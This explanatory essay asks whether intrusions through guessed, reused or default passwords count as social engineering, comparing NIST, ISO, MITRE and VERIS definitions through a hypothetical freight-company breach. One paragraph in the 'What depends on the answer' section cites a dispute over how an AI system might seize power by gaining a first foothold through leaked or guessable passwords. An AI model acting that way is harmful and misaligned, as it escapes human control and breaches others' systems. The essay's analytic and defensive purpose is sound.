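# Where social engineering ends: stolen passwords, guessed passwords and insecure defaults

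## How attackers get in with a password, and why it matters whether a person was deceived

Social engineering means getting past security by manipulating people rather than attacking machines. The standard examples are fraudulent emails and phone calls from impostors. Some intrusions involve no such contact but still depend on a person's mistake, such as choosing a common password, using the same password on two websites, or never changing a device's factory login. Security organisations define social engineering differently and do not all agree on whether it includes these intrusions.

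Two hypothetical intrusions show the difficulty. In both, a stranger ends up reading the email of Dana, who works in accounts at a freight company with three thousand employees.

In the first case, a woman calls the company's IT help desk late on a Friday. She gives Dana's name and job title and says she has a new phone, can't log in and has to finish a payment run before the weekend. The technician feels sorry for her, resets the password and reads out a temporary one. The caller uses it to log in to Dana's mailbox.

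In the second case, a program tries the password "Autumn2026!" once on each of the company's three thousand usernames, which are easy to compile because they all follow the same pattern. Dana chose that password in September, when the company made everyone pick a new one. The password opens only her account. This happens while she is asleep, and nobody phones her or anyone else.

The two logins look alike in the mail server's records because both intruders entered a correct username and password. Neither found a software flaw. The caller clearly manipulated a person, since she made the technician believe something false and act on it. The program is harder to classify. Whoever ran it never dealt with Dana, and she made her mistake weeks before the attack. Yet the attacker was counting on people's tendency to invent passwords like hers, and the attack works only because they do. There is a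 case for describing this as exploiting human psychology, and also for describing it as trying a likely password on three thousand accounts.

Attackers can get in through a reused, guessable or unchanged password, or through a system that somebody left open. Whether this counts as manipulating people depends on whether manipulation requires a false belief, a change in what somebody did, or only a lapse that a more careful person would have avoided.

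### Credentials, factors and footholds

In everyday use, a credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a session token. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more narrowly. In its *Glossary* of digital identity, a credential is the record that ties a person's identity to an "authenticator", such as a password. The everyday sense is more useful for describing intrusions, because an intruder presents the password or token itself.

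A session token is a secret that a person's browser holds after they log in to a website. The browser can present it to show that the login already took place, so the website doesn't ask for the password again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can present it too, and may get into the account without seeing the login page.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password at login. Under NIST's definition, the proofs must come from at least two of three types: something you know, something you have and something you are. A password followed by a PIN does not qualify, because a person knows both, but a password followed by a prompt on the person's own phone does. If the freight company had used MFA, the program would have had Dana's password but not Dana's phone. The caller might still have succeeded, because she could have asked the technician to register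 her "new phone" as well.

An initial access vector is the method an intruder first uses to get into a system. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK, which treats initial access as a separate stage in which the attacker gains a foothold. Some footholds last, and others disappear when somebody changes a password. An intruder whose foothold lets them read Dana's email cannot yet send the company's money anywhere, and may have to break into several more accounts before doing serious damage.

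### The ways in

NIST defines phishing as luring a person to a counterfeit login page, usually by email, and tricking them into revealing what the attacker needs to pose as them on the real page. MITRE uses the word more broadly, for messages that attackers send to gain access to a victim's systems, so an email with an infected attachment counts even if the recipient never types a password. MITRE also includes phone calls.

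Pretexting is inventing a situation, often by phone, to get a person to grant access or information. The attacker assumes a role, which takes more than telling a lie and sometimes means making up a whole new identity, according to MITRE's *CAPEC-407*, an entry in a separate catalogue of attack patterns. MITRE (2014) lists two approaches that Dana's impersonator used, posing as a fellow employee and targeting help desk staff, among those that most often work by phone.

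The border between phishing and pretexting is blurry. VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording security incidents, tries to separate them. In the version that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense matched to the ATT&CK catalogue, phishing always gets data from the victim, whereas pretexting is a dialogue around an invented scenario and transfers no data. The call to the freight company has features of both, because a technician who reads out a temporary password has gone along with an invented scenario and also handed over data.

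An attacker can carry out credential stuffing without talking to anyone. They take username and password pairs that leaked from one service and use a program to try them on others. This gets them into accounts whose owners reused the same pair. OWASP's *Credential stuffing*, an archived page from a foundation that works on software security, classifies the technique as a subset of brute force, which means attacking by making many attempts. The attacker is not quite guessing, though, because the pairs come from real accounts on another service.

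In the second intrusion, Dana's attacker used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Spreading out the attempts helps the attacker avoid lockouts. If a system locks any account after five wrong passwords, someone who tries a thousand passwords on Dana's account gets no further than the fifth. Someone who tries one password on a thousand accounts causes at most a single failure on each, which looks like a typing error. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020) notes that attackers may also choose a password that satisfies the organisation's complexity rules, and may slow their attempts down to avoid setting off alarms.

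Password spraying also doesn't require any particular victim. Suppose one employee in a thousand used "Autumn2026!" (a made-up rate), and each chose independently. The chance that the password would open at least one of three thousand accounts is then 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker can be fairly confident that someone uses the password without knowing anything about that person.

Default credentials are usernames and passwords that a manufacturer sets. They are often identical on every unit, so anyone who has read the manual for one device may be able to log in to the rest. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) covers preset logins on network equipment and applications, and accounts built into an operating system, such as Guest and Administrator on Windows.

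A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open even though its software works as designed. A typical example is a cloud storage folder of customer records that anyone can read. eSecurity Planet's trade-press article *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* lists this kind of example with needlessly exposed services and unchanged default credentials. An unchanged factory password can therefore be called either a misconfiguration or an insecure default.

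An infostealer is malicious software that copies saved passwords and session tokens from an infected computer. The attacker can use them to log in as the owner or sell them to someone who will. The theft may begin by deceiving someone with a fraudulent attachment, but the owner may also have only visited a website, since MITRE lists attacks that reach the browser during ordinary browsing.

An attacker who exploits a software flaw uses an error in the program itself and may not need a password. Fixing the flaw takes a corrected version of the software, whereas a misconfiguration can be fixed by changing a setting. MITRE nevertheless covers both in a single entry for attacks on internet-facing systems, where the weakness can be "a software bug, a temporary glitch, or a misconfiguration".

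These methods overlap and also follow one another, so "the first method" can be ambiguous. MITRE's "valid accounts" entry covers intruders who log in with the credentials of an existing account, as both of the freight company's intruders did. The phone call also fits the entry for voice phishing. Password spraying is not on the initial access list, because MITRE files it under brute force, as a way of acquiring credentials. An analyst recording how the intruders entered could therefore correctly write "valid account" for both, but would need two different entries to record how they got the passwords.

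### What depends on the answer

The choice affects what breach statistics appear to show. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of data breaches. The web page for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) first compares software vulnerabilities with stolen passwords as ways of getting in, then describes attackers as moving "from tricking people to exploiting systems". The comparison covers what attackers used to get in, not whether they fooled anybody, so it supports that description only if stolen passwords come from trickery. Some do, but an attacker can also get a password from a leaked database without ever contacting its owner.

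The phrase "human element" causes similar confusion. On the same page, Verizon puts stolen credentials under it, alongside phishing and social engineering. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's summary of the VERIS vocabulary describes only one category, "social", as exploiting the human element. That category covers deception, manipulation, intimidation and similar tactics. Unintentional mistakes and hacking are separate categories, and Verizon gives brute force as an example of hacking. An analyst using VERIS would therefore record the call to the help desk as social and the password program as hacking, but a reader who saw only a figure for the human element might not be able to tell them apart.

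Muncaster (2025), in *How to protect your organization from a pretexting attack*, an article on Verizon's website, counts both buggy code and mistakes at the keyboard as the human error that attackers usually exploit. That is true in a sense, since people write the code. But if a programmer's bug is as much a human failing as a technician's gullibility, then exploiting systems is no longer distinct from exploiting people, and the reported shift from one to the other loses most of its meaning.

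Money follows the label too. A company that believes its problem is gullible staff will buy training, and a company that believes its problem is weak logins will buy MFA. Verizon recommends both, as separate items. Against password spraying, however, MITRE lists account lockouts and other access rules, MFA and password policies, and does not list staff training. A course on spotting suspicious emails would have done nothing for Dana in the second intrusion, since she received no email. (A course on choosing passwords might have helped, though the company could get the same result more reliably by refusing to accept "Autumn2026!" in the first place.)

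Training is not the only defence against deception, because some login methods protect people even after they have been deceived. NIST defines phishing resistance as the ability of a login method to keep secrets from an impostor site "without reliance on the vigilance of the claimant", the claimant being the person logging in. With such a login, Dana could believe a counterfeit page was real and still have nothing useful to give it. It would not have stopped the phone call, which exploited the procedure for resetting a password. To stop that, the company needed a rule for how technicians check who is calling, which is only partly a matter of training. Whether an attack was "social" is therefore a rough guide to the right defence, and a company would still have to work out at which step it could have stopped the attack.

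How an attack is described also affects who gets blamed. Saying that an attacker manipulated someone casts that person as a victim, while saying that the attacker took advantage of a bad password suggests that its owner was negligent. The second description makes Dana look worse, perhaps unfairly, since her employer accepted the password and did not ask for a second factor. When an attacker uses default credentials, calling the intrusion "human error" doesn't specify whether the customer or the manufacturer was at fault. MITRE describes preset passwords as a serious threat to organisations that fail to change them after installation, which suggests that the customer is responsible, but one could equally blame the manufacturer for shipping every unit with the same password.

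Finally, the classification bears on a dispute about how an AI system might try to seize power. Some people think it would have to start by persuading or deceiving somebody, so a system without much persuasive skill would get stuck at the first step. Others think it could gain a first foothold by using a leaked or guessable password, without contacting anyone. The disagreement is partly about what such a system could do and partly about what counts as manipulation. Someone who counts every weak password as a way of manipulating people can say that the system "would have to manipulate humans" even if it never needs to talk to anyone.

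## What definitions of social engineering require

Most published definitions count the call to the freight company's help desk as social engineering, but not the password program. They differ on bribes, threats and similar cases, because some require a trick and others require only that the attacker get somebody to do something.

### Definitions that require a trick

NIST's *social engineering*, a page in the agency's glossary, collects definitions from several of its documents. The simplest is "an attempt to trick someone into revealing information (e.g., a password)". An attempt is enough, so the woman who phoned the help desk would still have been doing social engineering if the technician had hung up on her. But she has to be after information, so if the technician had only registered her "new phone" and told her nothing, a strict reader could say the call fell outside the definition.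 Another NIST definition covers that call because it includes tricks that get people to perform actions, such as opening a file that looks harmless. IIT-CNR's *Social engineering* (2019), a glossary entry from an Italian research institute, reproduces this broader definition.

The definition in NIST's current digital identity guidelines is harder to parse. It refers to deceiving an individual into revealing information, "obtaining unauthorized access, or committing fraud", and then to associating with that individual to gain their trust. This could mean that every case requires deception, or that getting unauthorised access counts without deception if the attacker gets it by winning a person's confidence. Someone who honestly befriends the technician and then asks for a favour would be a social engineer only on the second reading. NIST probably meant the first, since its other entries all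 mention trickery or deceit.

Under the deception test, which is based on what these definitions have in common, an attack is social engineering only if the attacker caused a person to hold a false belief that helped the attack. The technician reset Dana's password because he believed he was talking to her, so the phone call passes. The test is slightly stricter than NIST's definition, which includes failed attempts, but the difference doesn't matter for an intrusion that has succeeded.

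### Definitions that require influence

The international standard ISO/IEC 27033-3 defines social engineering more broadly, as the act of "manipulating people into performing actions or divulging confidential information", as quoted in SNIA's *social engineering*, a dictionary entry from a data storage trade association. The association's own examples are all tricks, but an attacker can also manipulate people with flattery, guilt or fear without telling them anything false. *Manipulate Human Behavior*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, notes that many interpersonal techniques "do not involve outright deception". For example, the attacker may put someone at ease until they let a useful fact slip.

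MITRE's other catalogue, ATT&CK, now has an entry for social engineering as a whole. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), created in April, describes attackers who "influence users to take actions" that lead to unauthorised access, disclosure of sensitive information and similar results. The methods it lists include threatening people with repercussions if they do not comply. A threat does not have to be a bluff to work, so this is wider than trickery. The entry also has an odd feature. MITRE files it under "Stealth", the part of the catalogue about avoiding notice, and mentions keeping technical traces to a minimum as part of the description. Phishing sits under initial access instead. (According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the catalogue reached version 20 in October. The entry's wording described here dates from May.)

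MITRE uses "social engineering" more broadly in some places than in others. Its *Phishing* (2020) classes all phishing as "electronically delivered social engineering", but a few lines later adds that phishing "may also involve social engineering techniques", such as posing as a trusted source. The second remark is redundant unless "social engineering" there means something narrower, such as impersonation. MITRE's *Phishing for Information*, which covers messages that seek data rather than try to run malicious code, defines its subject as an attempt to trick people. One can reconcile these descriptions by treating phishing as the deceptive kind of social engineering, but someone who read only the phishing entries would conclude that all social engineering requires deception.

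VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's breach reports, has one of the wider definitions, because its "Social" category includes intimidation as well as deception. Verizon describes a social attack as "influencing human behavior". Open Risk Manual's *Social Engineering*, which adapts its text from an American council of bank regulators, includes both views. It first calls social engineering an effort to deceive people, then lists blackmail and threats among the tactics.

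Practitioners sometimes define social engineering more broadly. Christopher Hadnagy, who trains security testers and has written several books on the subject, counts any act that influences a person to do something, whether or not it is in that person's interest. This includes honest persuasion. Suppose an activist truthfully tells a clerk that the freight company is dumping waste in a river, and the clerk gives the activist a password to find the documents. This would be social engineering under Hadnagy's definition, but probably not under ISO's, which uses the word "manipulating".

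The influence test follows the wide version. An attack is social engineering only if the attacker changed what some person did, by deceit, pressure, bribery or honest persuasion. The attacker has to act first, and the person has to respond. MITRE's detection advice has the same structure. For social engineering, MITRE recommends looking for sensitive actions, such as a password reset or the creation of a token, soon after a user has dealt with a message or the help desk. For brute force, it recommends looking for a run of failed logins followed by a successful one, which doesn't require any user to do anything.

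### Bribes and repeated login prompts

Bribery is the clearest case of influence without deceit. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customers' records. The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money.

The agents already had access to the records and took money to misuse it, so nobody needed to fool them. A briber may lie about who he is or what he wants the data for, but the bribe can work without that. The step that got the data out therefore passes the influence test and fails the deception test, while the planned calls to customers would pass both. Whether "the Coinbase breach" was social engineering depends on which step is meant. VERIS lets an analyst record several actions for one incident, so the bribe would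 go under Social and the copying under Misuse. *Threat Actions*, a copy of the VERIS documentation, reserves Misuse for people who already hold some trust from the organisation and use their privileges for the wrong purpose.

Repeated login prompts are a less clear case of social engineering. An intruder who has the password to an account with MFA can keep trying to log in, sending prompt after prompt to the owner's phone until the owner gives in and taps "approve". Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a vendor's advisory, calls this MFA fatigue and lists it, along with credential stuffing, among the attacks that intruders can automate.

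Suppose the freight company had turned on MFA, and the attacker, having found Dana's password, sent a prompt to her phone every few minutes from midnight until she tapped "approve" at two in the morning so that she could sleep. The attacker changed what she did, but whether he deceived her depends on what she was thinking. If she took the prompts for a fault in the company's software, she held a false belief that he caused and that helped him. If she guessed that somebody was trying to get in and was too tired to care, she had no such false belief. The company's records would show the same tap either way, so an investigator who applied the deception test would have to ask Dana, and she might not remember.

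In its entry on valid accounts, MITRE recommends training users to accept only valid prompts and to report suspicious ones. This training would do nothing to stop password spraying itself, but a user who receives a prompt can refuse it.

### Definitions built on weakness

Academic definitions often start from the victim's weaknesses instead of the attacker's methods. In *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021), Wang, Zhu and colleagues repeat a definition that three of them published in 2020. Under this definition, the attacker exploits a human vulnerability "through social interaction" to breach security. The attacker can use persuasion and influence as well as deception, so the attacker doesn't have to lie.

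The definition has two conditions, and the one about human vulnerabilities is much broader than the one about interaction. To build a formal vocabulary for the field, Wang and colleagues drew 350 terms from a collection of more than 450 studies. The terms include greed and fear, but also carelessness, laziness, ignorance and habitual behaviour. If those are human vulnerabilities, Dana's "Autumn2026!" is the product of one. The second intrusion still falls outside the definition because whoever ran the program never interacted with her. Wang and colleagues also contrast social engineering with "password cracking by brute-force", which they call a classical attack. They allow the attacker to be a bot, so a chatbot that talked the technician into resetting a password would qualify.

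"Interaction" can be minimal, however. *Illusion of Presence* (Khan, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2016 experiment in which researchers left 297 USB drives around a university campus and people plugged in 135 of them, or 45%. In a real attack of this kind, the attacker and the victim might never meet or exchange a word. Still, the attacker puts something in front of a person in the hope of a response, as the sender of a phishing email does. Those who picked up a drive presumably thought that somebody had lost it, so the case also meets the deception test. Password spraying differs from both because the attacker puts nothing in front of Dana.

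Some definitions do not require interaction. Khan and colleagues quote one from the literature that describes social engineering as "the practice of exploiting human characteristic(s)". Under the weakness test, a more precise version of this kind of definition, an attack is social engineering if it would have failed had someone been more careful. NIST, ISO, VERIS and MITRE do not define the term this way, but the idea is common in looser talk about human error. Of the three tests, only this one can classify an attack on a bad password as social engineering when the attacker and victim have had no contact.

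### How the tests fit together

Any case that passes the deception test also passes the influence test, provided that inaction counts as conduct, because a false belief can help an attacker only through someone's conduct. For example, a guard who thinks that the man carrying out a server is a repairman helps by not stopping him. But a case can pass the influence test without passing the deception test, as the Coinbase agents show.

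A technician who resets passwords for anybody who asks is an apparent exception. He believes the caller is Dana, but he would have done the same for a caller who gave no name. Because his false belief made no difference, the case fails the deception test on a strict reading. It still passes the influence test, because he would not have reset the password if nobody had called. Such cases are consistent with the nesting, but they show that a lie alone is not quite enough to pass the deception test. The lie must also have affected what the target did.

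An attack can meet the weakness test without meeting the other two, or the reverse. For example, a careful person can be deceived. Suppose the technician follows a sensible procedure, hangs up and calls Dana back on the number in her personnel file. The attacker has already taken over that number, which VERIS gives as an example of "Hijack", and answers the call. The technician now believes something false, even though he was not careless.

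The weakness test needs some limit on how much care to expect. A more careful technician would have made Dana come to the office with her passport, and it is always possible to imagine one more careful still. Without a limit, nearly every attack passes the test, even an attack on a software flaw, and the test can't separate social engineering from anything else.

The weakness test is useful only if it means a failure to take reasonable care, and someone must then decide what is reasonable. In the second intrusion, the lapse could have been Dana's or that of whoever set the company's password rules. The test as worded requires only "some person", so the intrusion meets it either way, but the test doesn't help decide who that person was.

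With reasonable care as the standard, the tests overlap without lining up:

- The technician who reads out a password without checking anything passes all three.
- The technician who rings back the hijacked number passes the deception and influence tests but not the weakness test.
- A bribed support agent passes the influence test alone, since he was dishonest and not careless. (If his employer let him see far more records than his job needed, the weakness test might pass as well, on the employer's account.)
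- Password spraying passes the weakness test alone.

Evidence that somebody was careless therefore does not by itself show that an attacker deceived or influenced them, or vice versa.

### What the definitions make of password spraying

Nearly every published definition excludes the second intrusion, though not always for the same reason.

| Definition | What it requires | Is password spraying social engineering? |
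|---|---|---|
| NIST | Tricking or deceiving a person | No. Dana believed nothing false |
| ISO, as reproduced by SNIA | Manipulating people into actions or disclosure | No. The attacker did not get her to do anything |
| VERIS | Deception, manipulation, intimidation and similar tactics against users | No. It counts as hacking |
| MITRE | Influencing users to take actions | No. It counts as brute force |
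| Hadnagy | Influencing a person to take an action | No. Nothing the attacker did reached her |
| Wang and colleagues | Exploiting a human vulnerability through social interaction | No. There may be a vulnerability, but there is no interaction |
| Loose definition quoted by Khan and colleagues | Exploiting human characteristics | Arguably yes |

Dana did act when she chose the password. But her employer, not the attacker, prompted her to choose a new one, and the definitions that mention influence or manipulation are about what the attacker does. The loose definition includes password spraying because people's habits make some passwords common. Whether relying on those habits amounts to manipulating the people who have them is a separate question. Of the stricter definitions, only that of Wang and colleagues settles it explicitly, with a remark about brute force.

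VERIS classifies more than guessed passwords as hacking. *vcdb-labels.json*, a file of labels for a public database of incidents recorded in VERIS, also lists "use of stolen creds" under hacking and defines it as the use of "stolen or default authentication credentials (including credential stuffing)". The name is misleading, because an attacker can find a default password in the manufacturer's manual without stealing it. Exploiting a misconfiguration has its own label, also under hacking. Every attack that depends on a reused, guessable or unchanged password, or on an open system, therefore counts as hacking.

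The VERIS label "Use of stolen creds" closely matches MITRE's categories. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS action.hacking.variety.Use of stolen creds Mappings* maps it to MITRE's entries on valid accounts, including default accounts, and on the reuse of web session cookies. VERIS and MITRE therefore both classify the login by what the intruder presented to the system.

If an attacker gets Dana's password by phishing and then logs in with it, VERIS classifies the login as hacking and the phishing as a separate social action in the same incident. The hacking label applies only to the login, so the owner of a stolen password may still have been deceived into giving it up.

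VERIS also does not count Dana's choice as an error. *Threat Actions* defines the Error category as things that people do, or leave undone, "incorrectly or inadvertently". It excludes anything they do intentionally or by default "that later proves to be unwise or inadequate". Dana chose her password intentionally, and it proved unwise, so an analyst following this rule would record only the attacker's guessing for the second intrusion. A factory password that nobody changed may fall under the same exclusion. A storage folder that an administrator made public by mistake would count as an error, because the documentation lists misconfigurations among its examples.

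VERIS records a slip as an error, but not a poor choice made deliberately. The weakness test groups the two together, because in both cases the person could have been more careful.

### How many listed attacks do not belong

Researchers who compile lists of social engineering attacks have included some that don't meet these definitions. Khan and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and concluded that 35% of the attacks it presents as social engineering do not qualify. Their examples include SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, and buffer overflows, which exploit errors in how a program handles memory. They also name ransomware, rootkits and session hijacking. Most of these attacks work mainly through code, even if some attackers deliver it by tricking someone.

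They used a "critical interpretive synthesis", a literature review in which researchers adjust the search as their ideas develop and try to build a new framework from conflicting studies. They searched Google Scholar and four publishers' databases for terms such as "social engineering attack" and "taxonomy". They found 49 social engineering attacks and 31 studies that discussed how to classify them. Eighteen of the studies proposed a taxonomy, and the other thirteen suggested ways to classify attacks without sorting them.

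This suits a field with disputed terms, but it makes the 35% a judgement rather than a measurement. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy is interpretive and that they read only freely available work because they lacked funding, which may have biased the selection. Their description of the method doesn't mention a second person sorting the attacks independently, so it is unclear how often two careful readers would have agreed. The figure is also a share of the attacks named in papers, not a measure of how often attackers use them, so a rare technique that appears in many taxonomies could count for more than a common one.

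They also draw the line in a different place from Wang and colleagues. They accept dumpster diving, or searching through rubbish for useful documents, as a social engineering attack, while noting that the attacker need not communicate with the victim. In its plain form, dumpster diving fails the deception and influence tests but passes the weakness test, because somebody could have shredded the papers. If that is enough, it is hard to see why SQL injection should be excluded, since a more careful programmer could have prevented it. A reviewer who required social interaction would have rejected dumpster diving too and might have arrived at a share above 35%, while one who applied the weakness test throughout would have rejected much less.

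The statistics in the paper's introduction deserve less trust than the review itself. There Khan and colleagues state that about 97% of cybercriminals exploit human behaviour and only about 3% use malware and technical vulnerabilities. They take the first figure from another literature review and not from any incident data. They attribute a similar figure, 98%, to Twitter in 2020 and cite nothing for it. They also describe a rise in annual costs from $6 trillion to $10.5 trillion as an increase of about 15%, when it is 75%. (Growth of 15% a year for four years gives almost exactly that rise, so they have probably mistaken a yearly rate for a total.)

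Even with better sourcing, the 97% figure would still depend on whether a guessed password, or a phishing email that installs malware, is counted as a human attack or a technical one. The same paper reports that the taxonomies it reviewed classify identical attacks differently.

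## Whether exploiting bad habits is manipulating people

Most published definitions of social engineering exclude guessed passwords, but those definitions could be too narrow. One can reasonably argue that anyone who guesses a password manipulates its owner, and citing a definition doesn't answer that argument.

### The argument that guessing is manipulation

The argument runs as follows:

1. People choose and reuse passwords in predictable ways.
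2. An attacker who tries common or leaked passwords uses knowledge of that psychology against them.
3. Using people's psychology against them is manipulation.
4. So trying common or leaked passwords is manipulation.

There is good evidence that people choose predictable passwords. In *Your Pa$$word doesn't matter*, an article on a Microsoft blog, Weinert (2019) listed the ten passwords that his team saw most in guessing attacks on the company's login systems. "123456" came first and "password" second. The list also included "1qaz2wsx", which looks random but runs down the two left-hand columns of a keyboard. Weinert added that "Summer2019!" satisfies most complexity rules and is easy to remember. Dana presumably chose "Autumn2026!" for the same reasons.

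Password reuse is common too. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, cited an estimate that a typical person had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, each used at 3.9 sites. The estimate is old, but ten years later Weinert still put the share of users who admit to reuse at 62%.

Attackers deliberately exploit these habits. Weinert's team found that most attackers who sprayed passwords tried only about ten over the whole attack, since a login server can shut them out once it detects them. They therefore pick the passwords that appear most often in earlier leaks. Some also tailor their guesses. Weinert suggested that an attacker targeting Microsoft might try "Office2019" or "XboxOne", which takes some thought about what the company's employees have on their minds.

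The claim that using people's psychology against them is manipulation is more open to dispute. The best support for it is the help desk call, which succeeded because the caller knew that people like to help a colleague who is stuck late on a Friday. If using that knowledge made the call manipulative, then an attacker who uses the knowledge that people put seasons in their passwords seems to be doing the same sort of thing. The password program was impersonal, but that doesn't rule out manipulation. Phishing is a standard example of manipulation, and someone who sends a phishing email to fifty thousand strangers knows nothing about any of them and expects only a few to click.

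Some researchers' wording also supports the argument. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) describes social engineering as a psychological attack that "exploits weaknesses in human cognitive functions". A tendency to pick the easiest password the rules allow could be one of those weaknesses.

### Predicting a choice and influencing it

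Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) covers theories that it bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, that it is a kind of trickery, and that it is pressure that falls short of coercion. Each theory has trouble with some examples. If manipulation is trickery, for instance, it is hard to explain why nagging seems manipulative, because nagging doesn't fool anyone. But all of these theories are about how one person influences another. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, calls it "one of many ways of influencing behavior", and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a way of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do.

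Dana chose the password "Autumn2026!" weeks before the attack, and she would have chosen it even if the attacker had never existed, so the attacker did not get her to do anything.

A burglar who knows that people hide keys under doormats is in a similar position. He lifts the mat, finds the key and lets himself in. He has used a fact about human psychology against the owner, but it would be odd to say that he manipulated her. If he had first phoned her, pretending to be a neighbour with a parcel, and asked where she kept the spare key, he would have manipulated her. He might know just as much about people in both cases, but he uses that knowledge to change what the owner does only when he phones her.

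The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in "using people's psychology against them", which can mean using a fact about people to predict what they have done or to get them to do something. Password guessing is prediction, whereas phishing is influence even when the attacker sends it in bulk, because the message gets some recipients to do something they would not otherwise have done.

It doesn't matter that Dana had already chosen her password. Suppose the attacker expects the company to demand new passwords in December and sets the program to try "Winter2026!" then. The attacker has predicted a choice she hasn't made yet, but still does nothing to influence it.

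Defenders of the argument might appeal to accounts of manipulation that mention weakness. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator tries to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by "playing on a supposed weakness". But under his definition the weakness is a means of influencing behaviour, so profiting from a weakness without trying to influence anyone would not be manipulation. Montañez and colleagues set a similar condition in their paper's introduction, where they define social engineering as an attempt to persuade a victim to act as the attacker intends. This definition is stricter than the line about cognitive weaknesses in their abstract.

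Noggle's newer theory, from 2025, comes closer to Dana's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Dana's password was arguably a mistake, but the attacker found it and did not induce it.

The most promising account for the defenders is Shlomo Cohen's, also from 2025, because he denies that manipulation has any strict requirements. He treats it as a matter of resemblance to clear cases and lists features that strengthen the resemblance, including getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. Password spraying has several of these features, since Dana doesn't see it coming and doesn't want her email read. However, Cohen's list is for judging how manipulative an influence is, and password spraying does not influence Dana at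 all. His account also rests on the metaphor of operating a person like a machine, but the attacker operated a login page while Dana was asleep.

Theories of deception lead to the same result. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which Ellin, a philosopher, holds that someone who deceives deliberately must want somebody to draw a false conclusion. The attacker doesn't need Dana to draw any conclusion. Philosophers dispute whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can also consist in keeping people from acquiring true ones, according to James Mahon's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008). On the wider view, an attacker who guesses slowly to avoid setting off alarms might be deceiving the company's security staff, but that deception would be about the attack and have nothing to do with Dana's habits.

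An attacker can combine guessing with manipulation. For example, the attacker might email the freight company's staff a false warning that hackers have stolen their passwords, wait for them to choose new ones in a hurry, and then try "Autumn2026!". This attack passes both the deception test and the influence test because the lie changed what people did.

The attacker could even do it without lying to the staff, by setting off an alarm that makes the company reset every password. In a similar example from Rudinow, a man pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal, and the officer takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. The man has manipulated her by arranging her circumstances. Dana's actual attacker didn't arrange anything, because her employer demanded the new password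 in September.

The attacker may also use little psychology. Someone who tries "XboxOne" has to think about people, but someone who works down a list of leaked passwords in order of frequency needs only to know how common each one is. If a faulty password generator had produced "1qaz2wsx" too often, the same attack would exploit that fault, and nobody would say it manipulated the generator.

The attacker still exploited Dana's habit. "Exploiting" includes taking advantage of something already there, as the burglar does with the key, and it can be just as harmful as manipulation.

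### What "being human" covers

A table in Weinert's article seems to support the opposite view. He lists seven ways attackers get passwords and how the user assists in each. For four of them his answer is "Being human", although he also mentions reuse for credential stuffing, curiosity and worry for phishing, and common passwords for password spraying. The last column below applies the influence test and is not from Weinert.

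| Attack | How the user assists, according to Weinert | Does the attacker get the user to do something? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential stuffing | Being human | No |
| Phishing | Being human | Yes |
| Extortion | Being human | Yes |
| Password spraying | Being human | No |
| Recording keystrokes | Clicking links, running as administrator, not scanning for malware | Sometimes |
| Searching an office or network for passwords | Writing passwords down, or using them for unattended accounts | No |
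| Cracking a stolen password database | None | No |

The four attacks under "Being human" have little in common from the attacker's side. Phishing deceives people, extortion threatens them, and the other two involve no contact with them. Each depends on a common human trait, such as a limited memory, curiosity or having something to hide. The column covers what the user contributes, so it can't show what the attacker did to the user. Weinert wanted to show that a stronger password seldom helps and that companies should turn on MFA, and he wasn't trying to define social engineering.

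The table is inconsistent even as a list of human contributions. Weinert writes "None" for cracking a stolen database, in which the attacker tests guesses against a company's scrambled passwords on their own computer. But the method he describes relies heavily on human habits. The attacker starts with more than 500 million passwords from earlier breaches, which he estimates would open over 70% of accounts, then tries song lyrics and news headlines. Later guesses follow common patterns, such as starting with a capital letter and ending with an exclamation mark. If password spraying succeeds because people are human, then most of this cracking does too.

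Elsewhere in the article Weinert draws a more useful distinction. He asks why anyone would bother to steal a database when they can "just find the password (reuse), guess it (spray) or just ask nicely (phish)". Only asking involves the user. (Extortion would be asking less nicely.)

### Whether the weakness test has a limit

Someone could accept all this and still call password spraying social engineering because it depends on a human failing, even though it doesn't manipulate anyone. Without some limit, this weakness test covers almost every intrusion. A software flaw is a programmer's mistake, and a server without the latest security update is the fault of an administrator who overlooked it or a manager who wouldn't allow the downtime. ISC2's *Swiss Cheese Security Incidents* (2023), an article from a professional body for security workers, similarly traces many incidents back to "human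 factors".

Counting only the account holder's failings is the wrong way to limit the test. It would include Dana's password and exclude the programmer's bug, but it would also exclude the call to the help desk, which is a standard example of social engineering. Dana holds that account and did nothing wrong before or during the call; the failing was the technician's. The limit would also exclude a storage folder that an administrator had opened to the public by mistake, since the customers whose records were inside had no say in the settings.

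A broader proposal is to count an attack as social engineering if it exploits the failings of people who use a system, but not those of people who build or run it. The technician could be considered a user of the password reset tool, but default credentials are harder to classify. A woman who leaves the factory password on her home router is both its user and its only administrator. An engineer at the freight company who does the same thing with the same model is running the system. It would be strange if an attack on her router were social engineering and an identical attack on his were not.

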